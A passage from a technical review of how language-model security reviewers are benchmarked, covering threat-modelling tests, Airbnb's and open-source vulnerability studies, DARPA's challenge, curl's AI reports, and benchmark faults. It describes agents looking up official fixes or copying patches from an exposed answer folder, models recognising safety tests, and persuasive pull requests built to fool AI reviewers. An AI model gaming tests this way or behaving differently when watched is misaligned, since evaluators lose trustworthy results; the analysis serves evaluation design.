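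*ACSE-Eval* (Munshi, Pathak and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 100 designs for Amazon's cloud. Two security engineers worked together on the reference threats for each design, so the paper can't measure how well they would have agreed independently. The models received code that defines the infrastructure and, in some runs, code for a diagram of how its parts connect. The table shows the share of reference labels that three models found when given both kinds of code and three worked examples.

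| Label the model had to give | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE category | 98.7% | 92.9% | 88.8% |
| OWASP Top 10 category | 90.0% | 85.1% | 71.8% |
| MITRE ATT&CK technique | 49.9% | 47.4% | 42.3% |
| CWE type | 39.1% | 32.0% | 27.9% |

STRIDE is a set of six broad categories: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. A model that named all six for every design would find 100% of the STRIDE labels without knowing anything about the designs. Naming every category would also work for the ten OWASP categories, but it is much harder with the hundreds of entries in CWE or in ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods. Scores fall as the labels become more specific, which suggests that the high STRIDE scores are weak evidence that the models understood the designs. The CWE scores may also be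 too low because some entries overlap.

Two smaller studies used STRIDE in a way even further from design review. *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) and *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) each gave models six threats to classify. The models didn't have to find the threats, so the results measure knowledge of the categories.

### Giving credit for the explanation

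A checklist scores much lower if the answer key requires an explanation tied to the design. Verreydt, Van Landuyt and Raciti, in *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, suggest that a useful threat description should pinpoint the design flaw, explain why it matters and fit the system. For the payment service, the test makers could give one point each for naming step 4, explaining that an outsider can send a retry, identifying the unpaid order as the result, and proposing a repair that works.

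*CESBench* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) graded explanations in this way. It asked 11 models whether each of 67 claims about cryptography on physical devices was true, and why. A wrong verdict scored zero, and a correct one earned marks only for its reasons. The models gave the correct verdict 88.5% of the time, but their explanations for those correct verdicts earned only 53.4% of the marks. The test used single statements rather than whole designs.

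A rubric has to award points for the right facts, because one that rewards thoroughness will favour a long checklist. *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a rubric for architecture overviews that gives higher marks for detail and for discussing future changes. Those criteria may suit a student project, but they don't measure whether the reviewer noticed the one step that lets an attacker in.

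Reference lists, like answer keys for code, can leave out real threats. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* tested models on 24 descriptions with 745 known threats, and the models identified some plausible threats that were not on the list. In the payment service example, a reviewer might reasonably ask what happens if the same genuine message arrives twice, even if the list omits that threat. In the evaluation of *Auspex* (2025), a threat-modelling assistant, experts judged whether each generated threat was realistic or a false positive, so a valid threat could earn credit without being on a reference list.

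*A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) measures 56 threat models against threats found by human novices and experts. Six tools produced the models for two systems that involve biometric login. The tools did poorly overall, especially on the threats that experts had found. A program matched the threats by similarity of meaning, so some apparent misses could be matching errors.

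### Diagrams of vulnerable applications

In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) checked threat modelling tools against known flaws instead of an expert's list of threats. They used two applications deliberately built with vulnerabilities for security practice, one with 7 known flaws and one with 63. They gave diagrams and descriptions of each application to their own tool, ThreMoLIA, which uses GPT-5, and to Microsoft's older threat modelling tool. An expert then decided which known flaws the resulting threats covered.

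ThreMoLIA covered all 7 flaws in the first application, compared with 4 for Microsoft's tool. In the second, a banking application with 63 flaws, ThreMoLIA covered 46 from the diagram alone and 58 when the researchers combined two runs with additional documentation. Microsoft's tool covered 35 and missed all 10 flaws in the bank's AI customer support. ThreMoLIA's combined result was still better on the other 53 flaws, covering 48 compared with 35 for Microsoft's tool.

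The applications contain the flaws, but a diagram may not show them. One of the seven flaws in the first application, like the invoice flaw, lets users reach other people's records. A diagram with a browser, a server and a database doesn't show whether the server checks who owns a record. A tool that lists this threat has identified something worth checking, which is a proper purpose of threat modelling, but it hasn't detected the flaw, since it would probably list the same threat for a repaired version.

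The scoring also did not penalize false alarms. Adamov and colleagues argue that a threat can be valid even if the application has no matching vulnerability, since there is no limit to the number of valid threats. That is reasonable for brainstorming, but adding threats to a list can never lower its score. A team deciding whether to approve a design needs to know which threats the design already prevents.

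### Contradictions between documents

Finding the false summary in the payment case requires comparing two parts of a document. In *Development of Automated Software Design Document Review Methods Using Large Language Models*, Fukuda, Nakagawa and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler version of this task at Fujitsu. They took pairs of matching design documents and planted two inconsistencies, such as a different name for the same process, in one document of each pair.

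GPT-4o found 96% of the inconsistencies in documents of up to 500 Japanese characters, 89% at 4,000 to 5,000 characters, and only 33% at 6,000 to 7,000. The model lost some information when it converted the documents' tables into a simpler format, but it also missed inconsistencies that remained afterward. In a trial at Fujitsu's automotive business, nearly 70% of design documents had more than 5,000 characters.

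These figures come from 2024 models, and current ones can probably handle much longer documents. Each length group had only five pairs of documents, so it contained ten different planted errors, however many times the researchers ran the test. A test maker should still vary the length of the document and the distance between the summary and the step it contradicts. A reviewer that finds the contradiction when both statements are on one page may miss it when they are 20 pages apart.

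None of these evaluations combines planted security flaws with false claims about them in the document, and perhaps no published evaluation does. The protocol descriptions by Xiao and colleagues would be a good starting point because they come in flawed and safe versions with formally checked answers. Test makers could add true and false summaries to both versions, ask reviewers to judge each protocol from the text alone, and use Tamarin's results on the reference models as the answer key.

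## Results on past vulnerabilities and in live projects

A planted-flaw suite can contain only the kinds of flaw its makers thought of. Companies and open-source projects also have records of accidental flaws found in their code. A team can test whether a reviewer finds one of these flaws by running it on the code from before the fix. The team can also run the reviewer on current code and ask the maintainers to check its reports, which measures how many are correct.

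### Airbnb's past vulnerabilities

Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri used vulnerabilities that Airbnb had confirmed and fixed. Some came from the company's bug bounty, which pays outside researchers for reports. Others came from penetration tests, in which hired specialists attack the company's systems, and from Airbnb's own engineers.

Their first test has 40 pull requests that each introduced one of these flaws. A language model searched the project's history for the pull request likely to have introduced each flaw, and one of the researchers confirmed each choice by hand. They left out flaws that took several pull requests to create, such as when one adds vulnerable code to a disabled feature and a later one enables the feature.

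The second test has 49 repository snapshots, each taken just before a vulnerability was fixed. To confirm each case, the researchers had a language model with the original vulnerability report look for the flaw in the code just before and just after the fix. They kept the case only if the model found the flaw before the fix and not after.

This check takes little work, but it is weaker than running an exploit that works on one version and fails on the other, because the model only reads the code. It may also make the test easier, since it removes any flaw that a model can't recognise even when given a description of it.

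The reviewers could open files, list folders and search for file names. GPT-5.5 judged whether their findings matched the flaw.

| Model | Flaws found in pull requests | 95% interval | Flaws found in repositories | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 38–67% | 61.2% | 47–74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 20–48% | 71.4% | 58–82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 9–32% | 36.7% | 25–51% |

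GPT-5.5 did best on pull requests and Sonnet 4.6 on repositories, but the wide intervals make both leads uncertain. After correction for seven comparisons, only GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.7 on pull requests remained significant. The models all reviewed the same cases, but the researchers compared them as if each had reviewed different ones. A McNemar test would have accounted for this.

The evidence that the ranking changed between the two tests is slightly stronger than the evidence for the ranking in either test. Sonnet 4.6 gained 30 percentage points relative to GPT-5.5, and a rough calculation from the published counts gives a *p* of about 0.04 for a swing that large. This is still weak evidence, because nobody would have picked out this comparison before seeing the results.

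The judge is another reason for caution. It couldn't decide on seven of Sonnet's pull requests and one for each of the other two models, and these cases count as not found. If Sonnet had found all seven flaws, its rate would be 50%, almost the same as GPT-5.5's. The judge was GPT-5.5, so it was also judging its own work. The researchers did not measure whether it favoured its own findings or compare its verdicts with human ones on a large scale.

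### Why the same model did better on repositories

In the pull request test, Airbnb instructed the model to report only problems that the change introduced, and to prefer missing a theoretical issue to raising a false alarm. In the repository test, Airbnb asked for a full audit, including a check that every entry point had working access control. The repository prompt also contained worked examples of flaws common at Airbnb.

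The repository prompt also gave the model a fixed list of files to audit, which the paper at one point calls a list of modified files. If those were the files the fix later changed, the list pointed the model towards the flaw. The repository results therefore probably overstate how well the models would search a large codebase without such a list.

All three models made about two to three times as many tool calls on repositories as on pull requests. On 12 of the 40 pull requests, Opus 4.7 opened no files and returned an empty list of findings. Most of these were small changes, such as a one-line edit to a parameter or a new feature flag. Opus 4.7 had read only the changed lines in these 12 cases, and a team that treats an empty list as approval would have wrongly cleared all of them.

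But the unopened files explain only part of Opus's low score. All seven of its detections came from the other 28 pull requests, a rate of 25%. If it had matched that rate on all 40, it would still have come last.

GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 usually opened files, but in about three quarters of their misses on pull requests, they reported no findings. Sonnet sometimes noticed a suspicious pattern, saw a similar authorization check on a neighbouring method, and stopped without confirming that the check covered the code in question. In one case, both models saw code that let anyone trigger a privileged operation. GPT-5.5 reported the attack, while Sonnet only called the code unconventional.

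The strict prompt probably explains some of this silence, but the test can't show how much. It contains no safe pull requests, so it can't measure the false alarm rate, and a model that reported more might simply have flagged code more readily. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri designed it to measure only detection. They don't count extra findings as mistakes, because some may be real. In one repository, the known flaw exposed private messages through one endpoint, but Sonnet reported missing authorization checks on five related endpoints instead.

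They also ran each model only once per case. When they had a model rewrite the prompt to address earlier misses, GPT-5.5's rate on pull requests rose from 52.5% to 57.5%. The difference is two flaws, and another run of the same prompt could easily have produced it.

### Known flaws and current code in open-source projects

Airbnb's test did not measure false alarms, but a larger study of open-source software measured both detection and false alarms. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 tools on 265 publicly known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java projects. It then ran the tools on 24 current projects or parts of projects, including several parts of the Linux kernel.

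Two of the tools were general coding agents, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. The others were four traditional static analysis tools, including CodeQL, and five specialised detectors built around language models. The table gives totals from the published results for the two agents and CodeQL.

| Tool | Known vulnerabilities found | Warnings on current code | Warnings judged false |
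|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 165 of 265 (62%) | 44 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| Claude Code | 192 of 265 (72%) | 131 | 103 of 131 (79%) |
| CodeQL | 37 of 265 (14%) | 6,874 | 704 of 829 checked (85%) |

Claude Code found more of the known vulnerabilities than Codex did. On current code, it gave three times as many warnings as Codex, but fewer correct ones (28 compared with 35). The percentages in the last column are shares of the warnings, not of the safe cases, so they can't be compared with the false alarm rates from suites.

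The agents knew what type of weakness to look for, so their task was easier than an ordinary review. Most of the specialised detectors did much worse than the agents. Of the two that handled C and C++, one found none of the 110 vulnerabilities in those languages and the other found two.

Codex also classified the tools' warnings, including its own, as correct or incorrect. People checked 621 of these classifications across all the tools and agreed with 94%. Because they checked up to five warnings of each kind for every tool and project, their sample should include most of Codex's 44 warnings. A strong bias towards its own warnings is therefore unlikely, though the 94% is an average over all the tools.

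The agents missed many flaws because they didn't know the project well enough. A memory leak occurs when a program reserves memory and never releases it. Large projects often have their own functions for reserving and releasing memory. When Li and colleagues gave the agents a list of these functions, detection of 50 known leaks rose from 68% to 90% for Codex and from 80% to 96% for Claude Code. The web shop's developers could likewise give a reviewer a list of the functions that load customers' data and the ones that check ownership.

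### What caused the false alarms

Li and colleagues also classified the causes of 5,896 false alarms. In 63%, the tool had mistaken a harmless operation for a dangerous one. In another 15%, it hadn't followed the code far enough into other functions, and in 9% it had overlooked something that made the code safe, such as a check on the input.

These shares describe the whole group of tools better than they describe current agents, because one specialised detector running on the older GPT-4 produced nearly a third of the false alarms. For Claude Code alone, the same three causes accounted for 42%, 19% and 18%. The researchers assigned each alarm to the first cause that applied and checked for mistaken operations first, so that category includes alarms that also had other errors.

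One of Claude Code's false alarms closely resembles the safe twin of the invoice endpoint, because in both cases the safeguard was in a different function from the apparent flaw. Claude Code reported a memory leak because a function could fail and return without releasing memory, but its caller always cleaned up after such a failure.

### DARPA's competition

The final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge tested seven teams' systems on flaws planted in real software. The systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. To get credit for finding a flaw, a system had to supply an input that triggered it. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86%. DARPA first gave the total as 70, which would have made the share 77%, and later corrected it.

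The 86% is the share of flaws that at least one of the seven teams found, using systems that combined language models with fuzzers, so it is not the detection rate of a single system or of a language model alone. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)*, found that ordinary fuzzing without a language model could trigger 34 of the 63 flaws. They ran the fuzzers under ideal conditions, and the organisers had made many of the C flaws easy to trigger because they mainly wanted to use those flaws to test repairs.

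The teams found 22 flaws that this fuzzing missed, probably in large part because they used language models. One team that found such flaws used only fuzzing and language models. In 15 of the 22 cases, though, the system had received a recent code change to examine, which narrowed the search.

Every team missed two flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, that could be reached only through exact encryption or encoding steps. Every team also missed flaws in a library for reading PDF files. Several flaws in that library made the program hang or run out of memory, and the first one that a system triggered kept it from reaching the rest.

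In a small test of false alarms, the competition's organisers also asked the systems to judge 13 security alerts, eight valid and five invalid. The best system got 10 right, while a system that accepted every alert would have got eight. The winning team's system wrongly matched two of the invalid alerts to flaws it had found.

While searching for the injected flaws, the teams also found real ones. DARPA counts 18, and Zhang, Park and colleagues count 25, perhaps because they differ on what counts as a separate vulnerability.

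### What maintainers receive

Outside tests and competitions, maintainers have to deal with whatever reports arrive. The most detailed record comes from Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project. In July 2025, he wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that only about 5% of the reports curl had received that year had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities (Stenberg, 2025). He classed about 20% as "AI slop", his term for worthless AI-generated reports.

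The low rate was partly due to curl paying for confirmed vulnerabilities, which gave people a reason to submit anything that looked plausible. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, Stenberg tried asking reporters to declare their use of AI, banning those who used it and publicly shaming them. None of this stopped the flood of reports, and the project ended its payments early in 2026.

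Some AI tools were already finding real flaws by December 2025. Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025* says that two of the week's six reports were clearly slop, but that people using AI tools had found all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication.

The reports were much better from March 2026. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem, although almost every report now involved AI. The share of reports that the project confirmed as vulnerabilities recovered to about 15 or 16%. Better models are one likely reason, but ending the payments had also removed a motive for sending junk, so the improvement can't be attributed to the models alone.

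There is less evidence from other projects. Stenberg informally polled maintainers of dozens of projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, and they described the same trend. The poll shows that curl isn't unusual, but it doesn't give the numbers of valid and invalid reports in each project.

### Forty-five reports in one email

In November 2026 the curl project received 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once from OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic scans important open-source projects. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' initial verdicts:

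| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug with no security impact | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the scanner's 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, but only five (11%) identified a real vulnerability. These reports excluded another 23 findings that the scanner had classified as ordinary bugs. The fix proposed in the completely wrong report would have introduced the vulnerability that the report warned about.

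The 11% also depends on what the project counts as a vulnerability. Curl had recently tightened its criteria for low-severity vulnerabilities, and its maintainers now classify unlikely problems as bugs more often. Some of the 36 might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier. A suite with one fixed answer for each case doesn't show these judgments, which maintainers have to make regularly.

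A human specialist with AI tools had a similar result. In June 2026, an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits spent a week on curl's code, presumably with OpenAI's models. The engineer listed 22 issues, and as of Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, the project was treating one as a confirmed vulnerability.

### Comparison with planted flaws

The field results on false alarms match those from the planted-flaw tests. Models that flagged safe code in AWS's benchmark often failed to recognise a safeguard, and Claude Code made the same mistake in live projects. At Airbnb, Sonnet tended to accept a nearby check, similar to how agents accepted unchecked claims in persuasive pull requests.

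Detection rates differ much more. Opus 4.7 rejected roughly 70% or more of the harmful changes in the suite of persuasive pull requests, but at Airbnb it found the flaw in only 17.5% of cases.

Several differences might explain this. The suite credited any refusal to approve, whereas Airbnb's judge required a finding that would have led developers to fix the flaw. The suite's test changes reversed security fixes, so they often visibly removed a safeguard, while Airbnb's developers had introduced their flaws during ordinary work, sometimes by adding something that looked harmless. Airbnb's prompt also discouraged uncertain findings. No experiment has separated these effects, but teams can't assume that a high rejection rate in such a suite will carry over to their own pull requests.

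GPT-5.6 Sol detected 56% of the real past flaws in the 265 changes that Yang and colleagues collected, when any finding could count. That is similar to GPT-5.5's rate at Airbnb, although the projects, prompts and judges were different.

Past flaws are not a fair sample of all flaws either. Every flaw in Airbnb's pull-request test had passed whatever review the company had at the time, so the test leaves out flaws that reviewers caught before the merge. It also leaves out flaws that nobody has found. The first omission probably makes the test harder than ordinary review, while the second may make it easier.

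### Why counting bugs doesn't give a miss rate

However many reports the maintainers confirm, they still have no full list of flaws from which to work out how many a reviewer missed.

A scan that finds few vulnerabilities can give a misleading impression of how many remain. *Mythos Finds a Curl Vulnerability* (2026) describes how the curl project learned that a scan by Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, had produced one confirmed vulnerability. In a single week the following month, the number of curl vulnerabilities awaiting announcement rose from 13 to 18. By November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026.

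A high count is just as hard to interpret, because it also depends on how many people are looking. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes in *The pressure*, Stenberg wrote that security reports in May 2026 were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate. Curl could therefore have confirmed more vulnerabilities in 2026 even if its code and each reviewer's ability had stayed the same.

Mills's formula appears to greatly underestimate the number of natural flaws in the projects used in DARPA's competition. Teams found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and 18 natural ones, so the formula gives 18 × 63 ÷ 54 = 21 natural flaws in total, which would leave only three unfound across all the projects. Curl was one of those projects, and its count for 2026 alone makes that estimate implausible.

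The comparison is inexact because developers may have introduced some of the 81 flaws after the competition, which covered only parts of curl. But it shows the problem with planting flaws that differ from natural ones. The competition rewarded flaws that an input could trigger visibly, usually by crashing the program. Stenberg estimates that a memory-safe language would have prevented only 14 of the 81, so most were not the memory errors that usually cause such crashes.

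Later discoveries can reveal some of the vulnerabilities a reviewer missed. A team can save each of its reviewer's reports with the exact version of the code. When somebody later finds a vulnerability, the team checks whether that version contained it and whether the reviewer reported it. Airbnb's test does much the same in retrospect. This gives a miss rate for flaws that were later found, which may be too low if other people search with similar models and find the same easy flaws.

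This method is slow because the team has to wait for the discoveries. To get more cases, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri suggest that security engineers write deliberately insecure pull requests for the company's real repositories and never merge them. The flaws would again be planted, but in code that the reviewer has to protect.

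## How a suite can give wrong answers

Most suites use public code and public vulnerabilities, so some of the answers may be in a model's training data. Insecure pull requests that a company writes for its own repositories and never publishes avoid this problem. Other faults in a suite can raise or lower a reviewer's score without any change in how well it finds flaws.

### Memorised answers

A model may report a public vulnerability only because its training data included the advisory or the fix. This fault, called contamination, usually raises the detection rate. It can also distort rankings, because more recent training data can include more of the advisories and fixes.

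The dispute over a suite called EVMbench shows how hard it is to measure the effect of seeing test cases in training. EVMbench tests agents on smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that often control large sums of money. OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released it in February 2026 and took most of its cases from public auditing contests. OpenZeppelin (2026), which audits smart contracts, objected that most of the contest reports dated from 2024 and 2025, while GPT-5.2's training data ran to August 2025. EVMbench cuts off web access during the test, but a model could still use what it learned in training.

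Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, collected 22 attacks on real contracts that happened after the release of every model they tested. The best agent found 65% of the flaws, compared with 47.5% for the best agent on EVMbench. If the EVMbench scores came from models remembering the flaws, detection should have been lower on the new cases.

This doesn't rule out memorisation, because the new cases may have been easier. Each had one severe flaw that an attacker had already exploited, while many EVMbench repositories have several flaws. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) says that agents sometimes stop after finding one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's drop from second place on EVMbench to last on the new cases is weak evidence of memorisation, because its detection rate fell only from 37.5% to 30.0%, and with 22 cases the 95% interval extends about 19 points either side of 30%.

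A better check uses two models whose training data ends at different times. Suppose one model's data ends in June and the other's in December, and the test includes cases published before June and cases published between June and December. If the first model's detection rate falls from 70% on the early cases to 50% on the later ones, while the second's falls from 70% to 66%, the later cases seem to be only about four points harder. Memory probably accounts for most of the remaining 16-point drop in the first model's rate.

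*OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) cites an analysis of software engineering benchmarks in which models passed leaked samples up to 4.9 times as often as other samples. That is the most extreme result, and leaked samples may also be easier. *SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026), the suite of pull requests with persuasive descriptions, has the same leakage problem because it reversed public security fixes. The paper acknowledges that its agents might approve even more harmful changes if the vulnerabilities were new.

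### Answers within the agent's reach

An agent with tools may be able to look up the fix. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) documents this in tests where agents had to repair known flaws. In one run, the agent's first four tool calls after reading the bug report all fetched web pages, and the fourth retrieved the official fix. In another, the agent searched the project's history for an earlier bug that the report mentioned, as a good developer would, and found a commit with the same change it needed to make.

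The researchers also found that an early version of their test let agents open the folder containing the answers. One agent read the official patch there and copied it exactly. A reviewer that only has to find the flaw could raise its detection rate by any of these routes.

Test makers can detect leaked answers by searching tool-call logs for web requests, later commits and evaluation files. To prevent leaks, Le and colleagues delete the project's history and start a new one that contains only the flawed version. They also keep the answers where the agent can't read them. Turning off the web search tool isn't enough, because an agent that can run commands can download pages without it.

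Deleting the commit history also removes legitimate evidence. An old commit in the web shop's repository might explain why the shared function compares the invoice's owner with the customer, and a reviewer at the company could read it.

Technical faults can lower a score instead. In the same study, the agent program Claude Code tried to send each command to a second model for a safety check, but the researchers' system had no connection to that model. This delayed each command by about two minutes. An agent with a one-hour limit could have run at most about 30 commands, and a scorer would have counted any unfinished case as a failure.

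### Clues from construction

Juliet's file names contain clues, as do the words "good" and "bad" in its function names. Korda and Evron point out that the file names state the type of weakness, and that the OWASP Benchmark has similar patterns. A reviewer can learn from such a name what to look for, though not whether the code is flawed or safe. If scoring requires the reviewer to identify the type, the name also gives away that answer.

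Test makers can look for clues with a text-only baseline, in which the reviewer gives a verdict from the file names, comments and descriptions without seeing the code. If half of 200 cases are flawed and the text contains no clues, the reviewer should get about 43% to 57% right. A result of 65% would mean that the text gives away some of the answers. Test makers can also check whether a simple program can predict the answers from the length of the code or the number of comments, though this finds only the clues they think to test.

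In the suite by Melo and colleagues, every pull request is harmful, and two models (GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6) wrote all the titles and descriptions. An agent could therefore score well by rejecting anything written in the models' style. Adding harmless pull requests with descriptions by the same two models would show whether an agent does this.

Testing whether systems rely on clues in the code itself requires other checks. In *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026), Semgrep, which sells a code scanner, tested five models and its own product on one repository with 27 flaws of the same kind as the missing ownership check in the invoice shop. When Semgrep repaired the flaws each system had found and ran that system again, all the findings disappeared. When Semgrep renamed the variables and functions instead, between 78% and 100% of each system's findings remained. The systems also flagged almost none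 of the similar but safe code.

These are good signs that the models responded to the missing check, not just to familiar names. But over five scans, each model found only about four to seven of the 27 flaws, and all five models missed the same 19. The repair and renaming checks cover only the flaws each model found.

Semgrep also noticed that the models found the flaw in code for downloading files but missed an identical one in code for listing documents. It suspects the models learned the first from tutorials, where file downloads are the standard example. This is plausible but untested. If Semgrep is right, a suite of textbook examples will overestimate how many flaws a reviewer would find in a company's own code, even if the model has never seen the suite.

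### Comparison with the original code

Planting a flaw in well-known software creates another shortcut. A model that has memorised the original code can report whatever has changed without understanding why the change matters. It may also recognise the safe twin, which is often that same code. The shortcut therefore both raises the detection rate and lowers the false alarm rate, so Youden's index doesn't reveal it.

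*AttackonCTF* (Rostami, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when models have access to the original design. It uses chip designs from three hacking competitions, whose organisers had planted 50 flaws in OpenTitan, a public design. One detector received only a list of differences between the original and altered designs. Another received the altered design along with passages retrieved from the original and a catalogue of weaknesses.

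The researchers then had a language model rewrite code and used a formal tool to confirm that the code still did the same thing. The table compares results before the rewriting and after the most extensive rewriting.

| What the detector received | Planted flaws found | Reports that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| List of differences | 83.3% → 54.3% | 67.2% → 15.5% |
| Altered design and retrieved passages | 77.1% → 48.9% | 69.2% → 15.3% |

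Assuming each correct report covered one flaw, the first detector's reports rose from about 62 to about 175, of which roughly 148 were wrong. Rostami and colleagues conclude that the models had been comparing the two designs instead of analysing the altered one. The increase in false reports fits that conclusion, since the models seem to have treated harmless rewriting as suspicious.

The experiment is weaker evidence about memory because the researchers gave the models the original in every test, so the models never had to remember it. Also, the first detector could analyse only the list of differences, which the rewriting filled with harmless entries, so it isn't surprising that its reports got worse.

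A more direct check would omit the original and rewrite the flawed version and the safe twin in the same way. If false alarms rise sharply on the rewritten twin, the reviewer is probably reacting to unfamiliar code. Proving that a rewrite preserves behaviour is usually harder for software than for chip designs, so test makers would often have to rely on ordinary tests and the original exploit.

### Wrong labels

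EVMbench's answer key also contained errors. In a March 2026 audit of the benchmark, OpenZeppelin concluded that at least four of the vulnerabilities labelled as severe don't exist. In one, a subtraction could supposedly go below zero and wrap round to a huge number, which would let an attacker drain deposits. But the contract's version of the programming language stops with an error when a subtraction goes below zero. In another, a customer could supposedly cancel the same order twice and get two refunds, but the first cancellation erases the information that a second would need.

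OpenZeppelin sells audits and announces its own AI tools at the end of its article, so it had a commercial reason to find fault with an automated rival. But it gave specific reasons from the code, which other people can check.

OpenAI and Paradigm don't appear to have replied publicly. The suite had 120 vulnerabilities at launch, according to Help Net Security's *Open-source benchmark EVMbench tests how well AI agents handle smart contract exploits* (2026). By July 2026, OpenAI's page gave the number as 117 without explaining the change. The makers may have removed some of the disputed cases, but the number fell by three and four cases were disputed, so there could be another reason.

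Paradigm's Yukseloglu (2026) says in *EVMbench* that every task has an answer key to confirm that it can be solved. OpenAI says it made sure that the flaws in the patching tasks were exploitable. In the detection tasks, however, the scoring checks whether an agent reports the same vulnerabilities as the human auditors, so it repeats any mistakes the auditors made.

Wrong labels lower careful reviewers' scores the most. Suppose 10% of the cases labelled "flawed" are actually safe. A careful reviewer that flags 90% of real flaws and 10% of safe code would have a measured detection rate of 82%, eight points below its true rate. A careless reviewer that flags 95% of real flaws and 80% of safe code would have a measured rate of 93.5%, only 1.5 points below its true rate.

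Four wrong labels out of 120 can change a score by at most 3.3 percentage points. That could reorder agents with similar scores, but it doesn't explain why the best agents missed half the flaws.

OpenZeppelin checked only audits from after August 2025, because the models were least likely to have memorised them. Peng and colleagues place only about four of the suite's 40 repositories in that period. At the suite's average of three flaws per repository, those four would contain about 12 flaws, so four wrong labels would be about a third of them. The older cases may have better labels because more people have had time to check them. A team that drops every old case to avoid contamination could end up with a less reliable answer key.

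Other collections may have much worse labels. Korda and Evron cite a study of common vulnerability datasets that found that 20% to 71% of the labels were inaccurate and 17% to 99% of the samples were duplicated. The duplicates make these collections look larger than they are.

To find wrong labels, test makers can re-examine the cases where several strong reviewers disagree with the answer key. They also need to check a random sample, because reviewers can make the same mistake as the answer key.

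### Selection by failure

Test makers often remove easy cases to save money and to show differences between strong models. Melo and colleagues had two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano, review 2,250 pull requests. They kept the 1,062 that at least one model approved, then tested eight agents on them, including agents based on the same two models.

Discarding these pull requests lowers absolute scores. An agent that rejected all of the discarded ones and half of the rest would have rejected 76% of the original set.

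It can also distort rankings. Suppose models A, B and C each reject 70% of harmful changes, and their mistakes are unrelated. The test makers use A and B to select from 100 changes:

| | B rejects | B approves |
|---|---|---|
| **A rejects** | 49, discarded | 21, kept |
| **A approves** | 21, kept | 9, kept |

Of the 51 changes they keep, A and B each rejected only 21, or 41%. C should still reject about 70%, so it appears far better than A and B even though all three are equally good. Running A and B again would remove the distortion if their mistakes were random, but not if they made the same mistakes each time. In practice, C would also find some of the same changes difficult, so the distortion would be smaller.

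Selection can't explain the whole gap between the best and worst agents in the suite, because Grok Code Fast, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Flash played no part in it and also did badly. Selection may still have put Haiku and GPT-5.4-nano at a disadvantage compared with those three.

The filter also makes it harder to compare the kinds of description. It kept a weak description only with the code changes where that description had got past one of the small models, so the description probably looks more effective than it is. Other descriptions were kept with partly different sets of code changes.

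AWS doesn't say in its article which leading models it used to harden the samples in its Deception Benchmark. Any of those models that were also among the 12 it later scored would have been at a disadvantage. If AWS finished the samples before Claude Opus 5 was available, this could explain part of that model's lead with the direct prompt.

The remedy is to also score every model on a random sample of the unfiltered cases. Test makers who need a harder set can use models they won't rank to select the cases.

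### When a model recognises the test

Since 2025, AI developers have reported that some models write during safety tests that they are probably being tested. If a reviewer is more careful when it detects a test, its false clearance rate will be lower in the suite than in daily work. Nobody seems to have measured this effect in code review.

The nearest evidence is that Claude Opus 4.7 tended to call the pull requests from Melo and colleagues deceptive. But a reviewer should recognise an attack, as it did here, and a real attack might have prompted the same remark. Agents could also do well without such remarks, since GPT-5.5 was among the best and called out malicious intent in fewer than 1% of cases.

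A suite can easily look artificial, and some precautions against other faults make this worse. For example, a repository with only one commit hides the fix but looks unlike a real project. Test makers can mix their cases with ordinary pull requests and ask the model which are tests. If it does no better than chance, recognition is unlikely to have affected the score much. If it does better, they still have to show that recognition changes its decisions, such as by placing the same changes in a normal review queue and comparing the verdicts.

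### Fixed texts and adapting authors

A suite with a fixed set of misleading texts measures only how the reviewer responds to those texts, but an attacker can read the reviewer's objections and try again. Melo and colleagues tested each pull request only once and acknowledge that this leaves out attackers who retry. Alexopoulos and colleagues studied deployed review tools and found that simple false claims almost never got a harmful change through, but text adapted to the tool's objections usually did.

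Repeated attempts give an author a better chance of getting a harmful change approved, even if the author doesn't adapt. If a reviewer approves a harmful change 5% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one approval in 15 attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. An author who learns from each rejection may do better.

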